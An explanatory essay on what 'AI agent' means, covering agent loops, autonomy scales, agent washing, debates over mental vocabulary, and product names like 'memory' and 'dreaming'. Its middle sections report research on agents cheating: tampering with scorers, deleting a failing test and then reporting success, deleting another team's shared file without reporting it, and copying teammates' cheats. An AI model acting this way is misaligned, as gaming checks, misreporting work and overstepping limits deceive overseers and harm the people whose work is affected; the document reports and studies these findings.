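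Maes argued that people were already overloaded and would have to delegate, because the web was too large and disorderly to display on a screen and most of its users had no training. Her best argument was that a good interface doesn't make anyone want to do the work. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't repair it. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let users set price limits and leave the haggling to an agent. A user could tell the agent to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out until two months were nearly up.

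Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes agreed that users must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said her slide on the subject could have been his. He was wrong to think that typed conversation with computers had failed and that human-like interfaces had no future, since chatbots now offer both. His point about responsibility has held up better, because a modern agent can do far more damage than a camera that focuses badly.

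Maes said she chose the word "agent" because the software acts on the user's behalf, as a travel agent does. She said she avoided "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent" because those terms caused even more problems. Shneiderman noted that Maes's company, Firefly, had previously been called Agents, Inc., and that he couldn't find the word "agents" on its website. In 1997 a firm could sell this technology without calling it an agent, but many firms now use the word to sell products that lack the technology.

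### How a current product agent works

Most product agents today work like the refund program. They run a language model in a loop until a stopping condition is met, and the model can use tools, which are ordinary programs that search, read files, send messages or make payments.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's Friday flight to Lisbon, and he tells his agent to get him there by 6 p.m. for no more than €100 extra.

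1. The software sends the model his request, the company's instructions and a list of tools, with the format for calling each one. The model outputs a call to look up the booking. The code fetches the booking and adds it to the text.
2. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a search for Friday flights. The airline's system returns one that arrives at 16:50 for €85, one at 17:20 for €60 and one at 19:10 for nothing. The code stores all three.
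3. The model outputs a request to book the 16:50 flight. Here the software can hold the request and show the traveller the price and conditions until he approves. If the product doesn't require approval, the request goes straight to the airline.
4. The airline's system returns an error, because somebody else has taken the seat. The code adds the error to the text, and on the next run the model outputs a request for the 17:20 flight. Whether the traveller has to approve again depends on whether the software treats his first approval as covering one flight or any flight under €100.
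5. The airline confirms. The model's next output is a message to the traveller with no tool call in it, so the loop ends.

The software would also stop if it reached a limit on time, money or number of runs, or if the traveller pressed a stop button. Stopping it would not undo the steps it had already taken. If the airline had already confirmed the new ticket, whether he could return it would depend on the airline.

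How well his €100 limit works depends on where the developer puts it. If it appears only in the text the model receives, the model will probably keep to it but could still output a request for a €140 ticket. If the payment code rejects anything above €100, that request will fail.

The loop is an old idea. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a 1994 description by Oren Etzioni and colleagues of a "softbot", an agent that issues commands to a software environment and interprets the feedback. In newer agents, a language model selects the commands, so the traveller can state his goal in ordinary words and the programmer doesn't have to foresee that the seat will be sold.

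### What companies mean by "agent"

One definition that Franklin and Graesser collected, from IBM, described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program with "some degree of independence or autonomy". Google's current definition is very similar: an AI agent is software that works towards goals and carries out tasks for its users, with the help of AI. Both definitions use "agent" as in "travel agent", and both leave open how much the software may do alone. Franklin and Graesser asked whether IBM's wording would include a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month. A buyer could similarly ask whether Google's wording includes a program that uses AI to write and send a weekly newsletter.

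Other companies mention limits when they describe their agents. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for businesses, it said its agents could answer questions, use company systems and "take approved actions". SiliconANGLE reported that firms using another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Work, can authorise sensitive actions in advance. In such a system, "approved" can mean that an administrator has allowed a whole class of actions and nobody reviews each refund or email.

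Companies that sell marketing software publicly disagree about what "agentic marketing" means. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a November essay in which Palmer, a media professor and consultant, compared how seven vendors use the term. Salesforce describes autonomous agents that plan and optimise campaigns, while Bloomreach describes giving a system a goal instead of a script. Klaviyo's definition includes human approval but Amazon's guide omits it, so two products with the same label could differ in whether a person checks an advertisement before customers see it. Palmer concluded that the term "currently means whatever the vendor selling it needs it to mean". Some critics accuse companies of keeping "agent" ambiguous on purpose, but conflicting definitions alone can't prove this.

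Palmer suggests that buyers ask whether a person or the software plans the work, whether anyone approves it, whether the product improves with experience, and whose interests it serves. These questions are sensible, although he sells advice on AI and didn't test any product against them. The last question is easy to overlook. A travel agent who earns commission from one airline may not find the cheapest flight, and an advertiser has similar reasons to be careful with an agent supplied by the company that sells the advertising space.

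### Dots and Muse

The personal agents of 2026 come closest to what Maes described. OpenAI launched Dots inside ChatGPT in September and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can proactively browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the app, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots also connect to the workplace programs Slack and Microsoft Teams.

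Meta's Muse is the main rival to OpenAI's Dot. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, and some such agents also report phone notifications.

"Proactively" means that the agent can start a task without a new request. If an email arrives about the cancelled Lisbon flight, the agent could begin looking for another before the traveller has read the message. It could still wait for approval before spending any money. Connecting an account determines what the agent can access, and someone who connects his email so that an agent can find a booking reference may also have allowed it to send emails. Users need to check separately which actions the agent will take without approval.

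OpenAI tests its agents on chores such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Most mistakes in these chores do little harm, but an agent with the same access could make more serious ones.

### Agent washing

Agent washing is selling an ordinary chatbot or script as an autonomous agent. It is a form of AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or exaggerating how much it does. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's technical standards body, told readers of Palmer's essay that his organisation sees "APIs being relabeled as agents". An API is an interface through which one program calls another, so this relabeling presents a tool that an agent could use as the agent itself.

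The best-known figure comes from the consultancy Gartner, which estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were genuine. Its press release didn't name the 130, so outsiders can't check its judgements. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, which need more of it if most vendors are fakes. The estimate is reasonable evidence that relabelling existing products as agents was common in 2025, but it can't reliably show how common the practice is now.

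A customer can sometimes detect a relabelled script by making something go wrong. If a seat becomes unavailable halfway through a booking, a script with no branch for this will return to its menu or stop, while a tool loop can search again. The test can mislead, since a good script may cover the common failures and a poor agent may repeat the same failed request. Agent washing can also make buyers underrate real agents, because a manager who has paid for two fakes may assume that the third product is fake too.

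### Scales of autonomy

Buyers can't tell from the word "agent" how much a product does on its own, so researchers have proposed scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Car makers' levels of driving automation are a later example. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, defined by what the user still has to do.

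| Level | User's role | Rebooking the Lisbon flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller asks for each search and each change |
| 2 | Collaborator | He and the agent share the work, and he can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks him whether he minds a stopover |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks him only if it gets stuck or before a risky step, such as paying |
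| 5 | Observer | The agent books the flight, and he can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues recognise that people may approve requests without reading them. A traveller who has pressed "approve" fifty times is unlikely to study the next request, which makes a level 4 product close to level 5 in practice.

A level number means little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues, where level 2 means the AI acts as a consultant, while level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale means the user does. It states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although other researchers have classified products already on sale as level 5 on Feng's scale. Both claims can be true, because an agent can complete a booking without its user's help and still depend on people to choose its tasks, pay for its computers and correct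 its mistakes.

### The AI Agent Index

The level 5 ratings come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a public database that began a year earlier with *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 edition sets four requirements for inclusion rather than choosing among definitions of "agent". A product must reach at least level 2 on Feng's scale. It must pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, reliably making at least three tool calls by itself. It must be able to change things on a computer, and it must handle a range of tasks. The researchers included 30 of 95 candidates. A product could meet all four requirements and still be left out, because it also had to be prominent, publicly available and usable for general purposes.

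Autonomy differed mostly by type of product. Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini ran at levels 1 to 3, since they usually do one set of actions and wait for the next message. Browser agents ran at levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, worked on its own once given a task, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Business platforms had different levels of autonomy in design and in use. On HubSpot's Breeze, a person sets up the agent and approval is on by default, but an agent triggered by a change to a customer record can run without approval.

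Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four, including Breeze, had none that the researchers could find, even though they could run on their own. These counts describe documentation, because the researchers relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked every developer for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments. The edition covers nothing after 2025, and Dots did not exist until later.

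### Which products meet which definition

These are the approximate results of applying the definitions to published descriptions of current products. The refund program is the shop's "AI agent" that only issues small refunds.

| Product | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser | 2025 AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
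| Scripted chatbot sold as an agent | Yes | No, it takes no initiative | No, it waits for each message | No |
| Refund program | Yes | Partly | Only during a request | No, it has one narrow task |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Mostly, within a task | Only during a task | Yes |
| Breeze agent with automatic triggers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if it keeps watching for changes | Yes |
| Dots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but too new for this edition |

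Muse probably belongs with Dots, since they compete for the same work. The strong notion has no column because it depends on how people describe a system as well as on what the system does. Many users will find it easiest to predict what any of the last four products will do by thinking things like "it wants my booking number", and in that limited sense all four are strong agents.

Russell and Norvig never meant their definition for sorting products, but a seller who uses it can truthfully call everything in the table an agent. None of the four tests requires agency in the everyday sense of having intentions and being answerable for one's actions. Dots pass more of the tests than a thermostat does because they can start tasks, use many tools and keep running.

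Even when a product is correctly called an agent, users can be unsure what it will do next. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so people may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat. For example, a traveller who types "is there a later flight to Lisbon?" may want only an answer, not an action on a website.

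## The argument over using mental words for machines

When an AI agent books a flight for a user who only asked about one, someone will probably say it "thought" he wanted to go. AI researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to use mental words for programs. Objectors worry about what these words lead people to assume, while defenders reply that programs are often harder to explain or predict without them.

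### Wishful mnemonics

The classic complaint came from inside the field, in McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". The name doesn't change how the program runs, but it may mislead a lot of people, above all the researcher. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince himself or anyone else that it performed some part of understanding.

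Programs of the time often stored knowledge as named items joined by links. *Truly Part of You*, an essay that discusses McDermott's test, repeats his example of a program that represents happiness as a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". If the programmer also replaces the other two names with random symbols, nothing related to happiness is left.

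McDermott's test still allows researchers to use the word, but puts the burden of proof on them. Ireson-Paine, who summarised the paper for programmers, goes further, saying that a program will never understand language, certainly not as a human does. McDermott's point about names doesn't support that prediction. Renaming also does less to weaken claims about language models than claims about the programs he had in mind. Nobody names a language model's internal parts during training, and a model that translates well does so whatever its developer calls it.

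### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

McDermott worried mostly about researchers fooling themselves and each other. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, are more concerned with everyone else who hears the words. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, as "newspaper" can mean a company or the paper it prints. LaCroix et al. call polysemy innocent when it is the ordinary flexibility of language, and strategic when the speaker benefits from the word having two meanings, either because different audiences will hear different things or because the speaker can later deny one of them. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, as in a pun.

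They call what goes on in AI "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker glosslights by using a technically redefined word in a way that suggests its familiar meaning, while still being able to fall back on the technical one. Suppose the shop with the refund program attracts customers by advertising an agent that "understands your problem". When a customer complains that it did not understand his at all, the shop replies that "understands" only ever meant sorting messages into categories.

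Mental words can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. LaCroix and colleagues think this can happen when a term is ambiguous, audiences interpret it differently, and institutions reward the more exciting interpretation. A researcher may write "reasoning" in a paper and mean only what the paper defines it to mean. The marketing department then repeats the word because it sells, and a journalist repeats it because the company used it. LaCroix and colleagues compare this to a political dog whistle, a phrase with a coded meaning for some listeners that other people can repeat without knowing the code.

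LaCroix and colleagues first describe strategic polysemy as something a speaker intends, and later allow that the speaker may sincerely mean only one thing. Dropping intent makes the charge easier to prove, since nobody has to show what a company was thinking, but it also makes the charge milder than it sounds. In everyday English, "strategic" and "gaslight" both suggest a plan, so a reader could easily come away with an accusation of deliberate manipulation, which the technical definition does not require. This gap between everyday and technical meanings is uncomfortably close to what LaCroix and colleagues accuse the AI industry of exploiting.

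Their analyses of particular words are more persuasive. In medicine, a hallucination is a vivid experience of something that isn't there. A language model that cites a nonexistent paper has no perceptions; it has produced a likely sequence of tokens, just as it does when it gets a citation right. The word "hallucination" hides this mechanism and encourages headlines like the one reporting a chief executive's claim that AI models "hallucinate less than humans". That claim treats two different kinds of failure as one.

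The word "reasoning" appears with both meanings in a single paper. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. They left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but they titled the paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 later used the word too. Qwen 3, a Chinese model, has a "thinking" setting that makes its responses longer. To apply McDermott's test, a developer could rename the setting "G0034", measure how much it improves the answers, and then decide how far the improvement justifies the word "thinking".

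An agent, in the everyday sense, deliberates and is often morally responsible for what it does. Google's definition of AI agents includes "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy to make decisions, and LaCroix and colleagues connect such descriptions with headlines like "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" If someone blames the agent, the company can explain that the agent is a loop that calls a model and some tools. These examples show how a company could switch to the technical meaning, but they are weaker evidence than a record of companies doing so when customers or regulators challenged them.

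### McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs

John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, defended using mental words for machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

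His simplest example is a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. He wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. In his account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its only goal is for the room to be OK. When it believes that the temperature is wrong, it signals the furnace, which is sensible given its goal.

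McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat, such as an opinion about whether the heat is on or beliefs about its own beliefs, and he saw no need to say that it understands the concept of cold. He also preferred the smallest set of beliefs that explains a machine's behaviour. If *B*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *p*) implies *B*<sub>2</sub>(*s*, *p*) for every state and sentence, but not the reverse, and *B*<sub>1</sub> explains the behaviour just as well, we should choose *B*<sub>1</sub>. By this rule, a stone that does nothing has no beliefs. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs to a machine either. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe any to a car, for example.

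He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but thought they helped with larger systems. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Each explanation would have a plumber check a different part. A time-sharing computer is a better example. If it won't run someone's program, perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. A technician who didn't write the system can often check such guesses without knowing much about how it works.

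Even people who have a program's complete code need such shortcuts. McCarthy pointed out that we usually can't observe a running program's exact state, and that simulating it along with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they have every number in the model but still have to run it to find out what it will do. McCarthy's argument resembles Dennett's case for the intentional stance, but McCarthy also wanted definitions exact enough to build into programs. He wrote that a program that plans trips will itself have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers.

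A critic could reply that the thermostat fails McCarthy's own test. If a man believes that the room is too cold, we can infer that he knows what a room is and might want a sweater. We can infer neither about the thermostat, so "believes" does not express the same information about it as about the man. McCarthy answered by ascribing mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a concept of mind, and he declined to argue with anyone who said a machine must do something more before it could have any of them. An engineer can probably keep the qualities separate in this way, but LaCroix and colleagues doubt that the public does.

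### "Cheating" as a measured quantity

Scientists often give ordinary words narrow definitions. In physics, a person standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and nobody considers this use of "work" deceptive. A defender of mental words can argue that "cheating" is acceptable for the same reason, as long as researchers define it by something they can observe.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, lists how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. Averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6%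 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal adds that the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%.

These figures pass McDermott's test. If Gray Swan renamed the column "G0035" and printed the definition above it, a buyer would have the same reason to choose a model at 0.8% over one at 62.8% for work that nobody will check. But the definition is wider than the everyday word. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If an employee did this, we would call them reckless, but probably not a cheat.

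Other researchers define the word differently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, uses it to mean cheating on a task to pass an automated check, which doesn't clearly cover the deleted file. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about models that pursue a goal through "unintended or unauthorised means", a description that includes the deleted file. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case it reported, but still described its figures as what its tool had detected "rather than an absolute claim" about any model. Comparing rates from two of these studies requires comparing their definitions first.

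Saying that a person cheated also implies that they knew the rule. CyberScoop reports that the models AISI tested did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and that fewer than half described the rule-breaking as wrong when a user challenged them. This may mean that "cheating" is too strong a word, or only that models are poor at describing what they have done. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, removed some of the doubt by telling the models the rule. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no such instruction and 8.5% with the strictest prompt. The cases in the 8.5% fit the ordinary meaning of cheating better, because those models had been told the rule.

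### "It only predicts tokens"

Critics of mental words often prefer to say that a language model only predicts tokens. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that can be used to compare this explanation with one based on goals. A user asked a coding agent to update a set of tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The agent couldn't get one test to pass, so it deleted it. It then reported the tests as converted, with a tick mark, although it had mentioned the deletion in the text it produced just before. Zhang and her team found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

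"It predicts tokens" can't explain why this agent deleted a test, because it is equally true of the agents in the other sessions. McCarthy required that ascribing a mental state to a machine distinguish its present state from other states it might have been in. "It was trying to get the tests to pass" meets that requirement because it implies that the agent would have left the test alone if the test had passed. McCarthy similarly defined a deliberate action as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. A researcher can check such a claim by changing the goal, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

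Kouremetis's results partly support the goal-based explanation. Under the stricter prompts, cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. A person determined to pass might also look for another way to cheat. But the stricter prompts made four of the models cheat more, which the goal-based explanation doesn't predict.

The results of Vaid's experiments are harder to explain by saying that the agents had a goal. Vaid let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Such agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. An agent trying to get its work accepted should copy cheats that were accepted and avoid those that were rejected. But when Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied it when it was marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked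 as rejected. A tendency to continue in the manner of the preceding text explains this better than a goal of getting work accepted does.

Describing a language model as a predictor of tokens becomes useful once someone develops the description into predictions about its behavior. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues that started from models' training in next-word prediction. The researchers expected models to be sensitive to how common a task or an answer is, and they found such failures even in o1, which OpenAI built for reasoning. Someone told that the model is trying to get the answer right would not expect these failures.

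The word "only" is also misleading about how developers train current models. After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They still produce tokens, but this training makes whatever output passes the check more likely. This could explain a habit of deleting failed tests, and it is compatible with both of the other descriptions. According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers also suspect that cheating comes from how developers train and align models, since they found no link between cheating and how capable a model was.

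### How plain wording can mislead

Avoiding mental words doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026), Colin Ashruf, an independent adviser, calls AI "a tool, a thing". He compares it to a brush on a spinning wheel that flings paint at a canvas, and says that neither one creates. A reader wouldn't guess from this comparison that an AI system can produce a working program or a correct proof of an open problem.

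Ashruf also writes that developers "know exactly what the algorithm does and how it does it". They know the training procedure and the arithmetic, but they can't tell from these how the finished model will behave. AISI had to look for cheating in its capability evaluations, and found it in all of them. Ashruf expects the technology to reshape office work, but he lists "basic code generation" among its strengths. That description would poorly prepare an employer for agents that can finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day.

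LaCroix and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call an agentic system "simply a loop" and locate its novelty mainly in the relabelling. The loop is old, but the program inside it can now handle far more situations. A user who is told that his agent is simply a loop doesn't learn whether it could empty his bank account, and he might give it more access than he should because he assumes a loop can't do much.

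### Words with a long technical history

The charge of ambiguity is weakest against terms that researchers defined long before companies had products to sell. LaCroix and colleagues concede in a footnote that "agent" has a legitimate history in reinforcement learning, robotics and decision theory. They object to its drift from technical into everyday settings, and they quote Rainer Rehak's view that such vocabulary does no harm when specialists use it among themselves. The objection therefore does not apply to a reinforcement learning paper that calls a program an agent. A company can also defend using the word for a model that calls tools in a loop, since that fits several definitions from the 1990s, but those definitions do not support every other ability the company claims for its product.

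"Reasoning" has an equally long history, but that history gives less support to the word's current use. In 1959 McCarthy proposed a program that would store facts as sentences in a formal language, draw inferences from them and act on its conclusions. Today researchers often apply the word to a model's intermediate text, even though each step isn't guaranteed to follow from the one before. The old definition doesn't automatically cover this use, so anyone who uses the word this way needs to define it again.

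A newer term can also be better. LaCroix and colleagues remark that people would once have said a system now called "misaligned" had a bug. But a bug is normally a fault that a programmer can find in the code and correct. A language model that deletes failed tests may have no faulty line of code, so calling its behaviour a bug would make it sound easier to fix than it is.

### A middle position

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to keep human comparisons and add other ways of thinking, an approach they call "both-and". They first tried to measure how common human-like language has become in research, using a score called AnthroScore. A program hides the word for the machine in a sentence, and an older language model estimates which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is

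*A* = log(*P*<sub>he or she</sub> / *P*<sub>it</sub>),

so it is above zero when a human pronoun fits better. If the model gave "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3%, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence in it scored above zero.

In the main archive of computational linguistics research, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. They also examined 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. They write that the share rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from over 40% to 48% for papers about LLMs. But the axis on their chart of the same data runs only from 12% to 30%, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact level. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone was misled, because an abstract counts even if its author defined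 every word with care.

Ibrahim and Cheng consider the assumptions behind the words more important than the words themselves. They discuss five assumptions and find that each has both helped and limited researchers.

| Assumption | Where it has helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like methods are the best way to train models | Having models write out intermediate steps | Letting them work on internal numbers without turning these into words |
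| Models should reason about human values | Training on people's preferences | Setting exact limits on outputs, as engineers do for control systems |
| Tests should resemble human tests | School and professional exams | Tests built around weaknesses peculiar to models |
| Human-like behaviour deserves human-like judgements | Identifying flattery and deception | Treating such behaviour as role-play |
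| Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows that anyone can use | Structured forms that show what the system can do |

The alternatives are worth pursuing, and some already work. Ibrahim and Cheng are less convincing when they attribute so much to anthropomorphism. They count the usual way of splitting text into tokens as a human-like method, although developers mostly choose tokens by how often they occur. They also write that readers label outputs as hallucinations based on whether they are useful rather than correct, but a fabricated citation is wrong even if someone finds it useful. Their main claim, that researchers rely too heavily on human comparisons, needs more evidence than a rising count of sentences with human-like language. Other researchers published the alternatives in the table while that count was rising, so the language didn't prevent them, though it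 may have made them less common.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers can check some of the claims in this dispute. To find out which description of a model better helps people predict its behavior, they could give one group a goal-based account and another an account of its training, then compare how accurately each group predicts what the model will do in new situations. They can test whether listeners who hear that a system has one mental quality assume it has others by describing the same system to different people in different words. They can also check whether companies fall back on technical meanings by comparing their advertisements with what they tell courts, regulators and dissatisfied customers. They would find it harder to establish whether mental words narrow research, because they can't repeat the past decade with a different vocabulary.

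Other parts of the argument would remain even if everyone agreed on those facts. Two people could know exactly what a model does when it writes out intermediate steps, and how much this improves its answers, and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. One may require only that the steps lead to better answers, while the other also requires that the model understand them. They might also disagree on the moral question of whether a company wrongs its customers when it uses a word correctly by its own definition but can foresee that many of them will misunderstand it.

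## How companies name and advertise AI products

Words for mental activity now appear on buttons and price lists as well as in research papers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sell models that "think", apps with "memory" and background jobs called "dreaming". Makers of companion apps go further and advertise chatbots that care about their users. Companies usually explain what these names refer to in their documentation or help pages, but rarely next to the slogan.

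### "Thinking"

When OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" models in 2024, it described them as "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". Wired quoted the phrase in a May 2026 article, *I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*.

These models take time to write their intermediate text, so the claim that they "spend more time" is literally true, and writing it usually improves their answers to hard problems. The "thinking" label therefore helps people choose between that setting and a quick one. But it may also lead them to assume that the intermediate text faithfully records why the model answered as it did, which nobody can guarantee.

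### "Memory", step by step

Computer engineers have called storage "memory" since the 1940s. Wired's article objects that today's "memories" are more human-like than that, citing a note that a user lives in San Francisco and hates cantaloupe. Such notes are more personal, but they are still stored data, as Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* shows.

If the shop with the refund program used this tool to help employees answer customers, the "memory" would be a folder of text files on storage that the shop controls. In Anthropic's example, the folder holds two small files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies.

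1. An employee asks for help with a customer's complaint. The shop's software sends the request to the model, along with an entry saying that the memory tool is available. Anthropic's system automatically adds an instruction, in capital letters, to view the memory folder before doing anything else.
2. The model outputs a request to list the folder. The shop's software carries it out and adds the file names to the text.
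3. The model runs again and outputs a request for the guidelines. The software adds the contents of that file, which include the lines "Always address customers by their first name" and "Use empathetic language".
4. The model runs once more, on a text that now contains the complaint and the guidelines, and drafts a reply.

If the customer then reads "I completely understand how frustrating this must be", the sympathetic wording comes at least partly from a line in a file.

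The model can also output requests to create, change or delete files. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". These file changes don't alter the numbers inside the model. *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's guide to its coding product, explains that each session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model can work from, and that written notes carry knowledge from one session to the next. If an employee rewrote the refund policy in the notes overnight, the model would "remember" the new version in the morning and have no other copy to compare it with.

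Consumer apps do more of this automatically. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly saved details when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, compares using that version to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its sources can now include files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the system looks for relevant details only when they are likely to improve a reply.

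*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the Claude app stores its notes in a list of short files that the user can read and edit. The app can also search old conversations, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear in the chat as tool calls. Claude's and ChatGPT's memory features used to differ more. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported in August 2025 that Claude searched past chats only on request, while ChatGPT used them to personalise any answer. A buyer who knew only that both products could recall past chats would have missed this difference, which matters a good deal for privacy.

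The human comparison is least helpful when a user wants something forgotten. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the detail less likely to come up but leaves the original source in place. That is all we expect of a friend we ask to drop a subject, but many people would expect a computer to erase the information. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and switching Memory off doesn't delete the chats. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps.

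People who dismiss "memory" as a marketing term may never look at the settings. The Decoder described the new ChatGPT summaries as "narrative dossiers", a name that fits them about as well as "memory" does. More people would probably check the privacy controls if the feature had that name.

### "Dreaming"

Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" at its developer conference on 6 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils 'dreaming' feature to help its AI agents self-improve* (2026), the feature reviews agents' work between sessions, looks for patterns and updates files that store preferences and other context.

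Anthropic's technical guide *Dreams* describes a "dream" as a background job in which a model reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds any patterns it found. The job usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The original store stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers pay for dreams by the token and can cancel one while it is running.

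Anthropic's guide introduces the feature as a way to "clean up" a memory store. "Memory clean-up" would have been a fairly accurate name, though it leaves out the search for patterns, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.

The comparison with sleep has some basis, because sleep seems to help people consolidate memories and the software also reorganises stored information between periods of work. Tech.co's *Claude Will Soon Be Able to ‘Dream,’ According to Anthropic* went further and said that the process closely mirrors what the sleeping brain does. The two processes have a similar purpose, but a program that rewrites text files doesn't work like a brain. A dream in the ordinary sense is also something a sleeper experiences, and nothing in Anthropic's description requires the software to experience anything.

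OpenAI uses the same name for the process that updates ChatGPT's memory in the background, and dates its own first version to April 2025. In OpenAI's example, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there.

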